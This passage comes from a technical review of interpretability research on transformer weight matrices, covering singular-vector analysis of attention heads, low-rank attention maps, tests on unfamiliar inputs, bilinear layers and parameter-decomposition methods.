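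Franco and colleagues also prove what the singular vectors should be when features overlap. Suppose a head should attend when feature x₁ is in the query and feature y₁ is in the key, and ignore everything else. Let the columns of X be all the features that can occur in a query, and let Σ_X = XXᵀ, which describes how they are spread over the space. Σ_Y is the same for the keys. After training, the QK matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors point along

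Σ_X⁻¹x₁  and  Σ_Y⁻¹y₁.

This operation, a form of whitening, turns the vector away from directions that other features also occupy. The singular vector is therefore a good detector of the feature, but may point in a different direction from it.

A two-dimensional example has two features: x₁ = (1, 0), which the head should detect, and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which it should ignore. Σ_X then has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and Σ_X⁻¹x₁ = (1, −0.75). Scaled to length one, this is (0.8, −0.6), about 37 degrees away from x₁. It is at right angles to x₂, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the head doesn't respond to x₂. A detector pointing along x₁ would respond to x₂ with strength 0.6.

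The singular vector (0.8, −0.6) points in a different direction from the feature. Multiplying it by Σ_X gives (0.8, 0), which has the right direction, but this requires knowing how all the other features are arranged. Σ_X is a multiple of the identity only when the features spread equally in every direction, and in that case the singular vector and the feature coincide.

The proof is less general than it sounds, because the whitening comes from the choice of target. With more features than dimensions, usually no matrix produces exactly the desired scores, so Franco and colleagues build the target from the whitened features. This amounts to a least-squares fit, which is a reasonable choice. They then show that training recovers this target and no other matrix. If two heads have the same attention on every input, their scores must differ by the same constant for all keys. Because the differences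 between keys cover every direction of the space, the two heads' QK matrices must be equal.

The theorem also covers only a head with one pair of features to detect. When there are several pairs, the singular vectors can match the features only if the features are orthogonal. In the toy model, the features can become orthogonal because only one head uses them. In GPT-2 Small, 144 heads and 12 MLPs share one residual stream, and feature directions that suit one head may not suit another. Methods that split a matrix into rank-one pieces without requiring orthogonality avoid this problem. If a head has more pairs to detect than dimensions, the toy model puts the least important pairs together on the smallest singular vector and keeps most of the others separate.

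A second theorem bounds the error when the features are spread almost evenly, using a measure of unevenness that is zero for a perfectly even spread. If queries and keys are equally uneven, the bound is informative only when this measure is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated it for GPT-2's features from sparse autoencoder dictionaries and got between 10 and 55, depending on the layer.

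They therefore tested such values by training heads on fixed toy features with unevenness of up to 50. The average cosine between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75 (an angle of about 41 degrees). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure uses the best match among ten singular vectors, and a random direction in ten dimensions would score about 0.6 on average. Undoing the whitening improved the match significantly.

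### Sparse attention decomposition

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can check alignment there only indirectly. If a head's singular vectors match features, and a pair of tokens contains only a few of the features the head detects, then only a few of the 64 terms in the score should be large. Franco and Crovella introduced this property in 2024 as sparse attention decomposition. To allow for softmax, Franco and colleagues apply it to relative attention, the score of one key minus the average score of the others.

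They examined Pythia-160M, a small model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. On one indirect-object prompt, they decomposed the relative attention of 12 heads from the known circuit. Early in training, many terms contributed. By the end, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full relative attention. In the trained GPT-2, a small number of terms was also enough for most heads over 128 prompts.

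A few large singular values could produce the same sparsity without any alignment. To rule this out, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values fixed, and the sparsity disappeared. The largest terms also often belonged to some of the smallest singular values, which agrees with Staats and colleagues' finding that small singular values can carry learned structure. Methods that keep only the strongest directions, such as projecting keys and queries onto a few dimensions, may therefore miss important terms.

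Counting terms can make a head look simpler than it is, because terms can cancel. For example, the terms 5, 4, −4 and −2 add up to 3, and the first alone exceeds that total, although the other three are also large. A separate measure of sparsity that uses every term also improved during training. Sparsity is still only indirect evidence that singular vectors align with features. Language-model activations tend to lean towards a few common directions, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may match those directions instead.

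Pythia, like most recent language models, uses RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text. The QK matrix is therefore different for every distance between two tokens. Merullo and colleagues could not compute their query and key scores for such models. Franco and colleagues found that in a toy model with RoPE, the QK matrix for distance zero still had singular vectors that matched the features, including a pair whose target score depended on position.

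### Masking the directions that a task does not need

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, asked how many singular directions GPT-2 Small needs for a given task. They decomposed the QK and OV matrices of every head and both matrices of every MLP, after folding each layer's constant offsets into its matrix. Each direction received a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its singular value. With the model's own weights frozen, they trained the masks to minimise

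KL(original ‖ masked) + λ × (sum of all masks).

The first term, the KL divergence, measures how far the masked model's next-token probabilities are from the original's. The second pushes each mask towards zero unless lowering it would increase the divergence too much.

In a QK matrix, a lower mask weakens the direction. In OV and MLP matrices, it replaces part of the direction's input with the value from a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the real one and has a different answer. A mask of 0.3 passes on 30% of the real value and 70% of the corrupted one. This keeps the activations within their normal range, but whatever the two prompts share, such as their grammar, still passes through every OV and MLP direction, so the masked model doesn't run on the surviving directions alone.

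Ahmad and colleagues used indirect object identification and two other tasks. In the greater-than task, the model has to continue "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a number above 14. In the pronoun task, it has to continue "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They counted a direction as removed if its mask ended at 0.01 or below.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
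|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | none given | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

A divergence of 0.21 means that the masked model's probability for tokens sampled from the original model's predictions is 19% lower than the original's, on geometric average. Exact match is the share of prompts on which the two models have the same top prediction. The masked model is close to the original by every measure on the pronoun task, but its accuracy is nine percentage points lower on the indirect-object task.

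The exact match of 0.33 on the greater-than task is poor and doesn't support Ahmad and colleagues' claim that removing over 95% of the directions had minimal impact there. Many years are correct answers, so a different top prediction may still be right, but without an accuracy figure we can't tell whether the masked model still compares years. The test prompts also had the same form as those used to train the masks, so the results don't show whether the same directions would be enough for text worded differently.

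### Readable directions and useful ones

The directions that survived were often not the largest. Ahmad and colleagues report that their selection gave a substantially lower KL divergence than choosing directions by size or at random. In the pronoun task, the strongest direction in the OV matrix of head 11.7 has a singular value of 22 and favours "herself", "Her" and "her", but its mask fell almost to zero. Its average activation was 0.755 in prompts about men and 0.774 in prompts about women, so it hardly distinguishes between them. A direction in head 10.9 kept a mask of 1. It has a similar word list and a singular value of only 9, so someone with access only to the weights would probably have picked the first direction instead, but its average activation was −0.27 for men and 0.65 for women.

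Despite its near-zero mask, the direction in head 11.7 may raise the score of "she" in every prompt. The corrupted prompt supplies almost the same value along this direction, so swapping one value for the other barely changes the output. For OV and MLP matrices, the masks pick out the directions that carry the *difference* between two prompts, not all the directions the model needs to produce its answer.

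To test whether the gendered directions control the pronoun, Ahmad and colleagues set each one to its average value for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of "he" answers to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" answers to "he". When they also doubled the singular values, the shares rose to 100% and 67%, and at five times the original strength both were 100%. The directions can evidently change the answer either way, but at their original strength they account for much more of the model's "he" answers than its "she" answers, so other parts of the model probably contribute to "she".

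Ahmad and colleagues also looked at what individual QK directions respond to in head 9.6, a mover head in the indirect-object circuit. The first direction, with a mask of 0.53, gives a very high score to the first token of the text and little or nothing to the rest. It did the same in other tasks. The seventh, with a mask of 0.64, separates names from actions. Names such as "Jerry" scored 3.5 on average, and words such as "went" and "gave" scored −4.4.

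The 28th direction had the highest mask value of the three, 0.97. Ahmad and colleagues describe it as marking the salience of named entities, especially at their first mention. "Kevin" scored 5.2 the first time it appeared and 2.1 the second, while "of" scored 0.15. The label doesn't fit perfectly, because "and" scored between 2.9 and 3.9, more than some repeated names.

The evidence for other labels is weaker. A direction in head 10.0 that supposedly favours the indirect object scores it above the other name in only 54–59% of cases, where chance would give 50%. In the greater-than task, one direction of head 9.1 gave its highest score to the year's last two digits in 91% of prompts, but its mask was close to zero. Several other directions in that head pick out the same token, which may be why this one was unnecessary.

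### What a single matrix cannot reveal

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove that inspecting one weight matrix on its own can be misleading. They start with a transformer that has random weights and is wider and four times as deep as some smaller transformer. With high probability, one can set some of the larger transformer's weights to zero so that it closely approximates the smaller one. Half of its layers then do the smaller transformer's computation, and the other half pass their input on almost unchanged.

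These pass-through layers can sit at any depth. So for any weight matrix in the large network, one can make its layer a pass-through layer and prune the rest to imitate either of two quite different transformers. The two pruned networks compute different functions, but that matrix is identical in both, and so is its SVD. An analyst therefore could not tell from its singular vectors which function the network computes.

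This proof shows that such cases exist among pruned random networks, but not that training produces them. Wen and colleagues' experiments on trained models concern attention patterns. Small transformers that solved the same bracket-matching task from different random starting weights ended up with very different patterns. The researchers say this doesn't contradict work that identifies the circuits of a particular model.

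Ablations partly address the objection because they run the whole network. Removing the same direction from the matrix shared by the two networks in the proof would damage a different behaviour in each. The experiments on inhibition heads used the singular vectors to form a hypothesis, then measured the drop of 7–14% in the running model. The masks and the pronoun swaps also depended on the model's final predictions.

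The labels for head 9.6 have less support. A high mask shows that a direction matters for the task, but the descriptions are based on which tokens score highly, and Ahmad and colleagues concede that they have not established the causal role of each direction. An ablation on one task also gives little evidence about what a direction does elsewhere. Merullo and colleagues partly checked this by running GPT-2 Small on ordinary web text. The inhibition heads were active mainly in lists and in other places where the model should avoid repeating a word, which fits their role in the indirect-object task.

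## Attention maps and the keys and queries behind them

Researchers who describe attention as low-rank can mean that the attention map, the table of weights between tokens, is close to a low-rank matrix, or that the keys and queries that produce the map lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Neither claim implies the other, and the evidence for them comes from different experiments. The claim about maps arose from attempts to reduce the computation that attention requires. The claim about keys and queries has led to more explanations, including one for a model with 70 billion parameters, but several of these held only partly on unfamiliar inputs.

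### A causal map always has full rank

Most language models use causal attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This makes the attention map triangular, with zeros above the diagonal. For a head that attends mostly to the previous token, the map over three tokens might have the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, here 1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. A square matrix with a nonzero determinant has full rank, so this map has full rank.

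Softmax gives every permitted token a positive weight, so the diagonal entries of a causal attention map are always positive. Because the map is also triangular, a map over n tokens has rank n in every head, trained or untrained. *Kronecker Mask and Interpretive Prompts are Language-Action Video Learners* (2025) gives this proof for the causal mask of a video model. Only the effective rank of such a map can be low, and that depends on how quickly its singular values fall.

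### One rule, hundreds of directions

Suppose that in one head each token attends only to the previous token, except the first, which attends to itself. Over 512 tokens, this map has one singular value of √2, 510 of 1 and one of 0. Capturing 90% of the map's squared size takes 460 directions, and the best rank-128 approximation captures only 25%. Yet one sentence is enough to describe the head completely. Real heads come close to this pattern, including one that Friedman and colleagues found in the first layer of a model trained on computer code.

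The rank of the map is its number of linearly independent rows, which here is close to the number of tokens. The description is short because the rows follow a regular pattern, which rank doesn't measure. Low rank doesn't guarantee a short description either. If all the tokens in a model without a causal mask shared one list of 512 attention weights, the map would have rank one, but describing an irregular list would take all 512 numbers.

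The keys and queries of a previous-token head can lie in just two dimensions. In the earlier example of tokens spaced evenly around a circle, each token's query pointed at its own key. Turning every query back by one step makes each token attend to the one before it. The table of scores still has rank two, but the attention map has nearly full rank. Two dimensions would be awkward in practice because neighbouring tokens get almost the same score. With 512 tokens, the scores would have to reach about 66,000 for the previous token's score to exceed its neighbours' by 5. A few more dimensions solve this problem. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, cite a proof that about log n dimensions are enough for any sparse pattern over n tokens.

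Such large jumps in rank may be uncommon, because *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) points to evidence that softmax raises the rank much less in practice.

### Where the claim about maps came from

An attention map over n tokens has n² entries, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work of computing the map. In *Linformer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for an approximation that takes less computation. They computed the singular values of the attention maps in two sizes of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on texts of 512 tokens, and averaged them over 10,000 sentences. In every layer and head, the largest singular values made up most of the total, and their share was larger in the higher layers. RoBERTa's tokens can attend in both directions, so its maps are not triangular like those of causal models, and the results may not hold for causal models.

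Wang and colleagues also present a theorem under the heading "self-attention is low rank". Let P be the attention map, and let w be the vector containing one coordinate of the value vectors for each of the n tokens. Their theorem is that for any such w there is a matrix P̃, of rank proportional to log n, for which P̃w is close to Pw. But this is true of every matrix P, however high its rank, because the rank-one matrix (Pw)wᵀ/‖w‖² maps w exactly to Pw.

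The proof uses a random low-rank matrix chosen independently of w, which would give a stronger result, but this construction fails for some maps. For 512 tokens and a tolerance of 50%, the formula in the proof gives a rank of 250. At that rank, the typical error for the previous-token map is about 140% of the length of the correct output. The measurements on RoBERTa are therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

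The Linformer uses learned matrices to condense the n keys and n values of each head into k of each, so the map has only n × k entries. With k = 128 and texts of 512 tokens, it predicted missing words nearly as well as a standard transformer. After fine-tuning, it averaged 91.75% on four language tasks, compared with 92.25% for RoBERTa. This shows that a network can learn to work with low-rank maps, but not that the maps of an ordinary network are low-rank. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) points out that condensing a text along its length mixes earlier and later tokens, which makes a causal mask hard to maintain.

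Truncating the maps of a trained model is a more direct test. *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) does this for a causal model of simple children's stories. The model's perplexity was 10.6 with maps truncated to rank 33 and 49.7 with maps truncated to rank 3. Models trained from the start with narrow keys and queries did better at every matching rank limit. The comparison favours them somewhat, because a causal mask can raise the rank of a map above the limit set by narrow keys and queries. In the paper's oscillator-based model, the masked maps had an effective rank of around 40, by a measure that equals r for a matrix with r equal singular values.

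### Ranks before and after softmax

Softmax takes the exponential of each score, then divides each row by its total. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) finds that the matrix's singular values fall steeply after the exponential step and more slowly after the division. This is probably because a few rows can dominate the matrix before the division. If one row's scores are all 5 higher than another's, its entries are 148 times as large, but after the division both rows add up to one. The effective rank before the division can therefore understate how many patterns the finished map contains.

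In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Lee (2026) compared the QK matrices of five language models with the scores they produce on real text. The scores came from 256-token passages of five books, including works by Dickens and Darwin. Lee subtracted each row's average score, which doesn't change the softmax, and counted how many singular directions hold 90% of the squared size.

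| Model | Width of each head | Directions in the QK matrix | Directions in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

These are medians over heads. The weights are close to full rank, but what they compute on a given input is not, as Yu and Wu also found in vision transformers.

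Lee then kept only the strongest components of the scores and applied softmax. Ten components held about 90% of the scores' squared size, which is a fair approximation, but the resulting attention map was only rough. A typical head put 16–23% of each token's attention in the wrong place, and for the worst token in a passage the share was 45–66%. With 20 components, the typical error fell to 9–15%.

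Lee concludes that the important directions change with every context, so no fixed projection could replace the full keys and queries. But the measurements show only how many directions each passage needs, not whether different passages need the same ones. A nearly full-rank QK matrix doesn't show that the directions change either, since the activations could occupy the same few directions in every text. This matters for interpretation because a person can label ten directions that recur across texts, but not a new set for each passage.

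### What narrow heads cannot compute

A head can also have a simple purpose that requires keys and queries in every dimension. Amsel and colleagues study a head that must find which of several vectors is closest to a given one. If the vectors all have unit length, a single head can do this with a QK matrix equal to a large multiple of the identity. This matrix has full rank and equal singular values, so its singular vectors are arbitrary. An analyst who examined them one at a time would miss the rule, which is to attend to the most similar vector.

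Amsel and colleagues prove that low-rank heads are a poor substitute for full-rank ones. If the vectors have d dimensions and each head has rank r, keeping the squared error below ε takes at least roughly (d/r)^(1/ε) heads, even when there are only two vectors to choose between. They also trained transformers to find the *farthest* of 16 vectors in 64 dimensions. One-layer models with full-rank heads learned the task, and their QK matrices came out very close to a large negative multiple of the identity. One-layer models with 128 heads of rank 32 failed. Similarly, *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that transformers fail at a regression task, in which they infer a rule from examples in the prompt, unless their head width is close to the input dimension.

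Extra layers help, as Amsel and colleagues prove that two layers of rank-one heads can find the closer of two vectors with a number of heads proportional to d³/ε². However, they conjecture that no fixed low-rank model can do this for arbitrarily many vectors. Their theorems assume inputs spread evenly in all directions. Lee's measurements suggest that ordinary text is much less spread out, so language models may seldom reach this limit.

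### Three dimensions in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how DeepMind's large language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Each prompt lists four answers labelled A to D and ends with an opening bracket, so the next token should be the right letter. The questions came from six topics of a standard knowledge test, chosen because Chinchilla does well on them. They found that earlier heads bring information about the content of the right answer to the last token. A group of "correct letter" heads then attends from the last token to the label of the right answer and raises that letter's probability.

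To work out what the keys and queries of these heads encode, they ran 1,024 prompts and recorded the keys at the four labels and the query at the last token. They subtracted the average key and the average query, which didn't help to tell the labels apart, and computed an SVD of the centred keys and queries together. Three directions accounted for 65–80% of the variance. In the head with the largest direct effect on the answer, the keys formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, one for each letter. The queries were more scattered but pointed towards the cluster of the right answer.

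Three dimensions are to be expected with four labels, because four points span at most three dimensions after subtracting their average. The more informative results are that the keys for each label stay close together across questions, and that the queries line up with them.

The three directions were enough for the task. Lieberum and colleagues took the attention these heads computed on one question and inserted it while the model processed another. Attention computed from the three-dimensional keys and queries changed the answer as effectively as attention from the full ones. The team reduced only the keys at the labels and the query at the last token to three dimensions, and kept the averages. The three directions therefore explain how the heads choose among the labels, but not how they find the labels in the prompt.

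### "Nth item in a list"

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the subspace encodes an item's place in a list, and tested this by altering the prompts. Replacing the line breaks with periods or semicolons made no significant difference, nor did removing the introductory sentence. The labels' position in the text could not explain the result, because the prompts had different lengths.

With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the three directions recovered only a third to half of the loss. The new keys and queries pointed in roughly the same directions as the old ones but were shorter, so they produced weaker preferences among the labels. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the correct-letter heads paid almost no attention to the labels.

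The subspace thus partly represents list position in general and is partly specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe the heads, with variable names such as "item_nums", but warned that the names are only approximately right. The program implies that a list labelled 1, 2, C, D would work like any other, but their results give no reason to trust that prediction. They recommend keeping the linear algebra for a precise account.

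### Looking for a subspace that encodes a chosen property

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for the directions in queries and keys that carry a chosen property, whereas an SVD of all the keys and queries finds the directions that vary most. They average the product qkᵀ over query-key pairs that match in this property and subtract the average over pairs that don't. An SVD of the difference gives the directions. They count the singular values needed to account for 99% of the difference's squared Frobenius norm.

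They applied this to heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits or animals. In Llama, each of five categories gave a matrix of rank one. This is partly a consequence of the method. If the queries and keys vary independently within a category, the matrix equals the average query times the difference between two average keys, which always has rank one. Swapping the five-dimensional category component of two keys moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other, so the heads must also use something else. Swapping five random dimensions moved far less.

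In a second task, the model had to remember which object was in which box. It might be told that the hat is in box O and the jam is in box Z, and then asked where the jam is. It can find the answer by the object's place in the order or by its name. The subspace for order had two or three dimensions, and the one for names had nine or ten. Swapping either component moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Lee and colleagues built the order subspace from prompts whose question was always about the same object. It also worked on questions about other objects, so it passed at least a limited test on new inputs.

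The method requires guessing which property to look for. In a toy model, it recovered the correct ranks when the head had room for all the features, but not when the features were in superposition.

### A readable algorithm that fails on new inputs

Friedman and colleagues more thoroughly tested simplified keys and queries on new inputs. Each layer of the bracket models described in the opening section has one attention head with 32-dimensional keys and queries. Plots of the strongest singular directions suggest a simple algorithm in which the first layer works out how deeply each bracket is nested and the second uses this depth to find the most recent bracket still open. In the second layer, the direction of a key or query encodes depth and its length encodes position. The algorithm resembles one that other researchers had written by hand for the same task.

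Friedman and colleagues fitted the SVD to 1,000 training sequences and scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners. Four dimensions were enough on familiar bracket structures but not on unfamiliar ones. The familiar test sequences were at most 30 brackets long, so the researchers tested short and long unfamiliar sequences separately. The gap appeared in both groups, so length alone doesn't explain it.

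The original model was about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. A version with eight dimensions made similar mistakes at shallow depths, where both models attended to brackets two levels away from the right one. At depths 11 and 12, however, the reduced model often failed where the original succeeded. Replacing the keys and queries with cluster centres, instead of projecting them, produced the same kind of gap.

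Friedman and colleagues studied models of computer code that predict one character at a time and have four layers of four heads, with 64-dimensional keys and queries. They reduced one head at a time to 16 dimensions and measured how often the predictions still agreed with the original model's, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement differed little between Java and unfamiliar programming languages for spaces and Java's reserved words, but differed more for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. That head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Copying a name requires attending to exactly the right place, whereas many nearby clues can help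 to predict a space.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that, besides the loss of weak features, these gaps may occur because the training sequences do not use some of the directions that matter for new inputs. If so, fitting the SVD to more varied data would help, though it might not help with weak features. The plots for deeply nested brackets are consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it by repeating the fit with deeper sequences.

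Some new inputs cause little or no trouble. In a task that translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, reduced models matched the original equally well on new combinations with the verb "jump", and longer commands produced only a small gap. Chinchilla's random-letter results suggest that the problem also occurs in larger models.

### Later tests on unfamiliar inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied 270 small transformers that learned to classify bracket sequences as valid or invalid. The training data fitted two rules equally well. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires correct nesting. Only new sequences such as ")(", with equal numbers but wrong nesting, reveal which rule a model has learned.

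Attention patterns on the familiar data helped to predict which models would follow the nesting rule on new sequences. Models usually followed it if they had heads that attended differently to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Li and colleagues then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, which amounts to discarding its keys and queries. Accuracy on familiar sequences fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on new ones often changed substantially. The two effects were weakly correlated, at 0.24. A drastic simplification can therefore look harmless on familiar inputs even when the discarded part matters elsewhere, as with the reduced keys and queries.

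A useful predictor need not be part of the mechanism. In models with one common type of these heads, removing the attention patterns made the models follow the nesting rule more often. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on new inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly warns that any simplified stand-in for a model can match its outputs while using a different algorithm. The original may still have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the stand-in.

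Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result for causal analysis in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly in tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, features with a known causal role in the model's behaviour predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to their role. Huang and colleagues predicted whether a model's answers are right, whereas Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many models has learned. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for the study of training dynamics, recommends treating an explanation as a hypothesis about when a model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change that.

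## Splitting weight matrices into rank-one pieces

Many weight matrices in language models have too many important directions for anyone to examine them all. One approach is to write such a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, only a few of which matter on any one input. An SVD also gives rank-one pieces, but here the directions need not be orthogonal, so the number of pieces can exceed the matrix's rank. A decomposition into ten thousand pieces is still usable if only a few dozen affect a given prediction.

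Most of the possible decompositions have nothing to do with how the network works, so each method needs a further criterion for choosing among them.

### Bilinear layers

An ordinary MLP applies a nonlinear function between its two matrices, so an SVD of either matrix doesn't show what the whole layer computes. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this problem by changing the architecture. A bilinear MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input, entry by entry:

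g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

A third matrix maps the result back to the length of the residual stream. Many current language models use almost the same layer, but first pass one of the two factors through a nonlinear function. In language-model tests, bilinear layers reached the same loss as this version in the same training time, but a slightly higher loss on the same amount of data.

To analyse such a layer, one picks a direction in its output, such as the direction of a known feature. The output along it is a weighted sum of products of pairs of input coordinates, or xᵀQx for some symmetric matrix Q. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … and orthogonal eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of length one, so

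xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

This formula is exact and requires no data. Keeping the terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best low-rank approximation of Q.

Take the product x₁x₂. Its matrix Q has zeros on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If each coordinate is 1 when some feature is present and 0 otherwise, their product is a logical AND. When only one feature is present, the squared-sum and squared-difference terms are both ¼ and cancel. When both are present, the squared-sum term is 1 and the squared-difference term is 0. An approximation that keeps only the squared-sum term correctly gives 1 when both features are present, but gives ¼ instead of 0 when only one is. Neither eigenvector corresponds to a single feature, so a reader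 has to consider them together to recognise the AND.

Pearce and colleagues found almost exactly this structure in a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on children's stories. They used a sparse autoencoder to get the output features. One feature is active on negations such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It should respond when the text contains both a negation and a tendency towards negative words. Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the terms cancel. Adding a negation strengthens the positive term. An approximation using only these two terms has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation.

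They picked this circuit by hand, but they also measured many features in three bilinear transformers, at about two-thirds of the depth of each. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and the average rose steadily as they added more. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. These figures are encouraging, but a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variance. They also cover only the inputs on which the feature was active. On other inputs the correlation was generally lower, so the approximation may often predict that a feature is active when it isn't.

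The results for small image classifiers are stronger. For handwritten digits, keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors for the digit 5 respond to its top stroke in different positions, and separate training runs produced similar eigenvectors, with cosines of 0.8 to 0.9. In another test, the network had to answer "true" if an image x resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. The analysis gave one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector v measures similarity to the target. It detects both the target and its negative because they produce opposite values of v·x, which have the same square.

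Classifiers trained without added noise also had eigenvectors that put weight on pixels at the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Without running the network, Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design edge patterns that made the classifier misread digits. The eigenvectors were therefore readable and also revealed a real weakness in the network.

In deep models, the method needs a sparse autoencoder or some other source of output directions, so it isn't entirely independent of data. Its eigenvectors have to be orthogonal, which Pearce and colleagues expect will make them harder to interpret when many of them matter. The method also only applies to models with bilinear layers.

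### Learning the pieces by removing them

No comparable formula exists for ordinary MLPs, so researchers have tried to find the pieces by training. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, published in January 2025, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component can span every matrix in the network, and the components must sum to the network's weights. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components. Training adjusts the components so that this reduced network reproduces the original output, while a penalty on their ranks favours components that use fewer directions and layers. The method aims to minimise the length of the description needed for each input.

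*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identifies three weaknesses in this method. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. The user has to choose k in advance, and the wrong choice gives the wrong components. Gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

One method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and measures their importance by shrinking or removing them. For each input, a small trained network assigns every piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear. Training penalises both the resulting change in the output and the importance values. A piece can therefore keep a high importance only if shrinking it changes the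 output.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested stochastic decomposition on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One stores five features in two dimensions, as directions that form a regular pentagon. An SVD of its 2 × 5 matrix returns at most two pieces, and because the directions are evenly spaced, the two singular values are equal and the choice of pieces is arbitrary. Stochastic decomposition started with 20 pieces and ended with five of noticeable size, each of which mapped one feature to its direction in the plane. The directions were correct to three decimal places and the lengths to within 1%, whereas the attribution-based method made the pieces about 10% too short.

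A decomposition that allows unlimited pieces might produce spurious ones. To test for this, the researchers inserted an identity matrix, which simply copies its input, into the two-dimensional part of the network. A plausible but wrong solution has five pieces fₖfₖᵀ, one for each feature direction fₖ. Each piece alone copies its own feature perfectly, but all five together multiply every vector by 2.5. Random ablation exposes the error because it leaves some of the supposedly unnecessary pieces partly in place. The method found two pieces, the fewest that can form the matrix.

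The stochastic method doesn't always give such a clear answer. In another toy network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the attribution-based method had split the output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function, but the stochastic method found 50 pieces that always act together. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their own result more accurate and blame a badly chosen k for the earlier one. But their method also produces about one piece per function if the penalty on importance is too high. It would be harder to tell which setting is right in a language model, where nobody knows the true mechanisms.

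### Adding an adversary

Random ablations mostly test average cases, and a rare combination of removals may still wreck the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore add an adversary that searches for the worst combination. This work, led by researchers at the company Goodfire, was the first to apply parameter decomposition to a whole language model. Its training objective has five terms:

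½ KL(random) + ½ KL(adversarial) + α Σ gᵖ + β × (frequency penalty) + γ ‖W − Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ‖²

The KL terms measure how far the predictions move from the original model's when random or adversarial multipliers shrink the unimportant pieces. Gradient ascent finds the adversarial multipliers, within the same limits of g and 1. The third term penalises importance, and its exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes the term behave more like a count of the pieces in use.

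The frequency penalty is larger for one piece that matters half the time than for two that each matter a quarter of the time. Without this penalty, a single piece can serve two unrelated purposes, one when the input along its reading direction is positive and another when it is negative. The last term keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original matrix. The method treats any remaining difference as an extra piece with importance zero, so the predictions should not depend on it.

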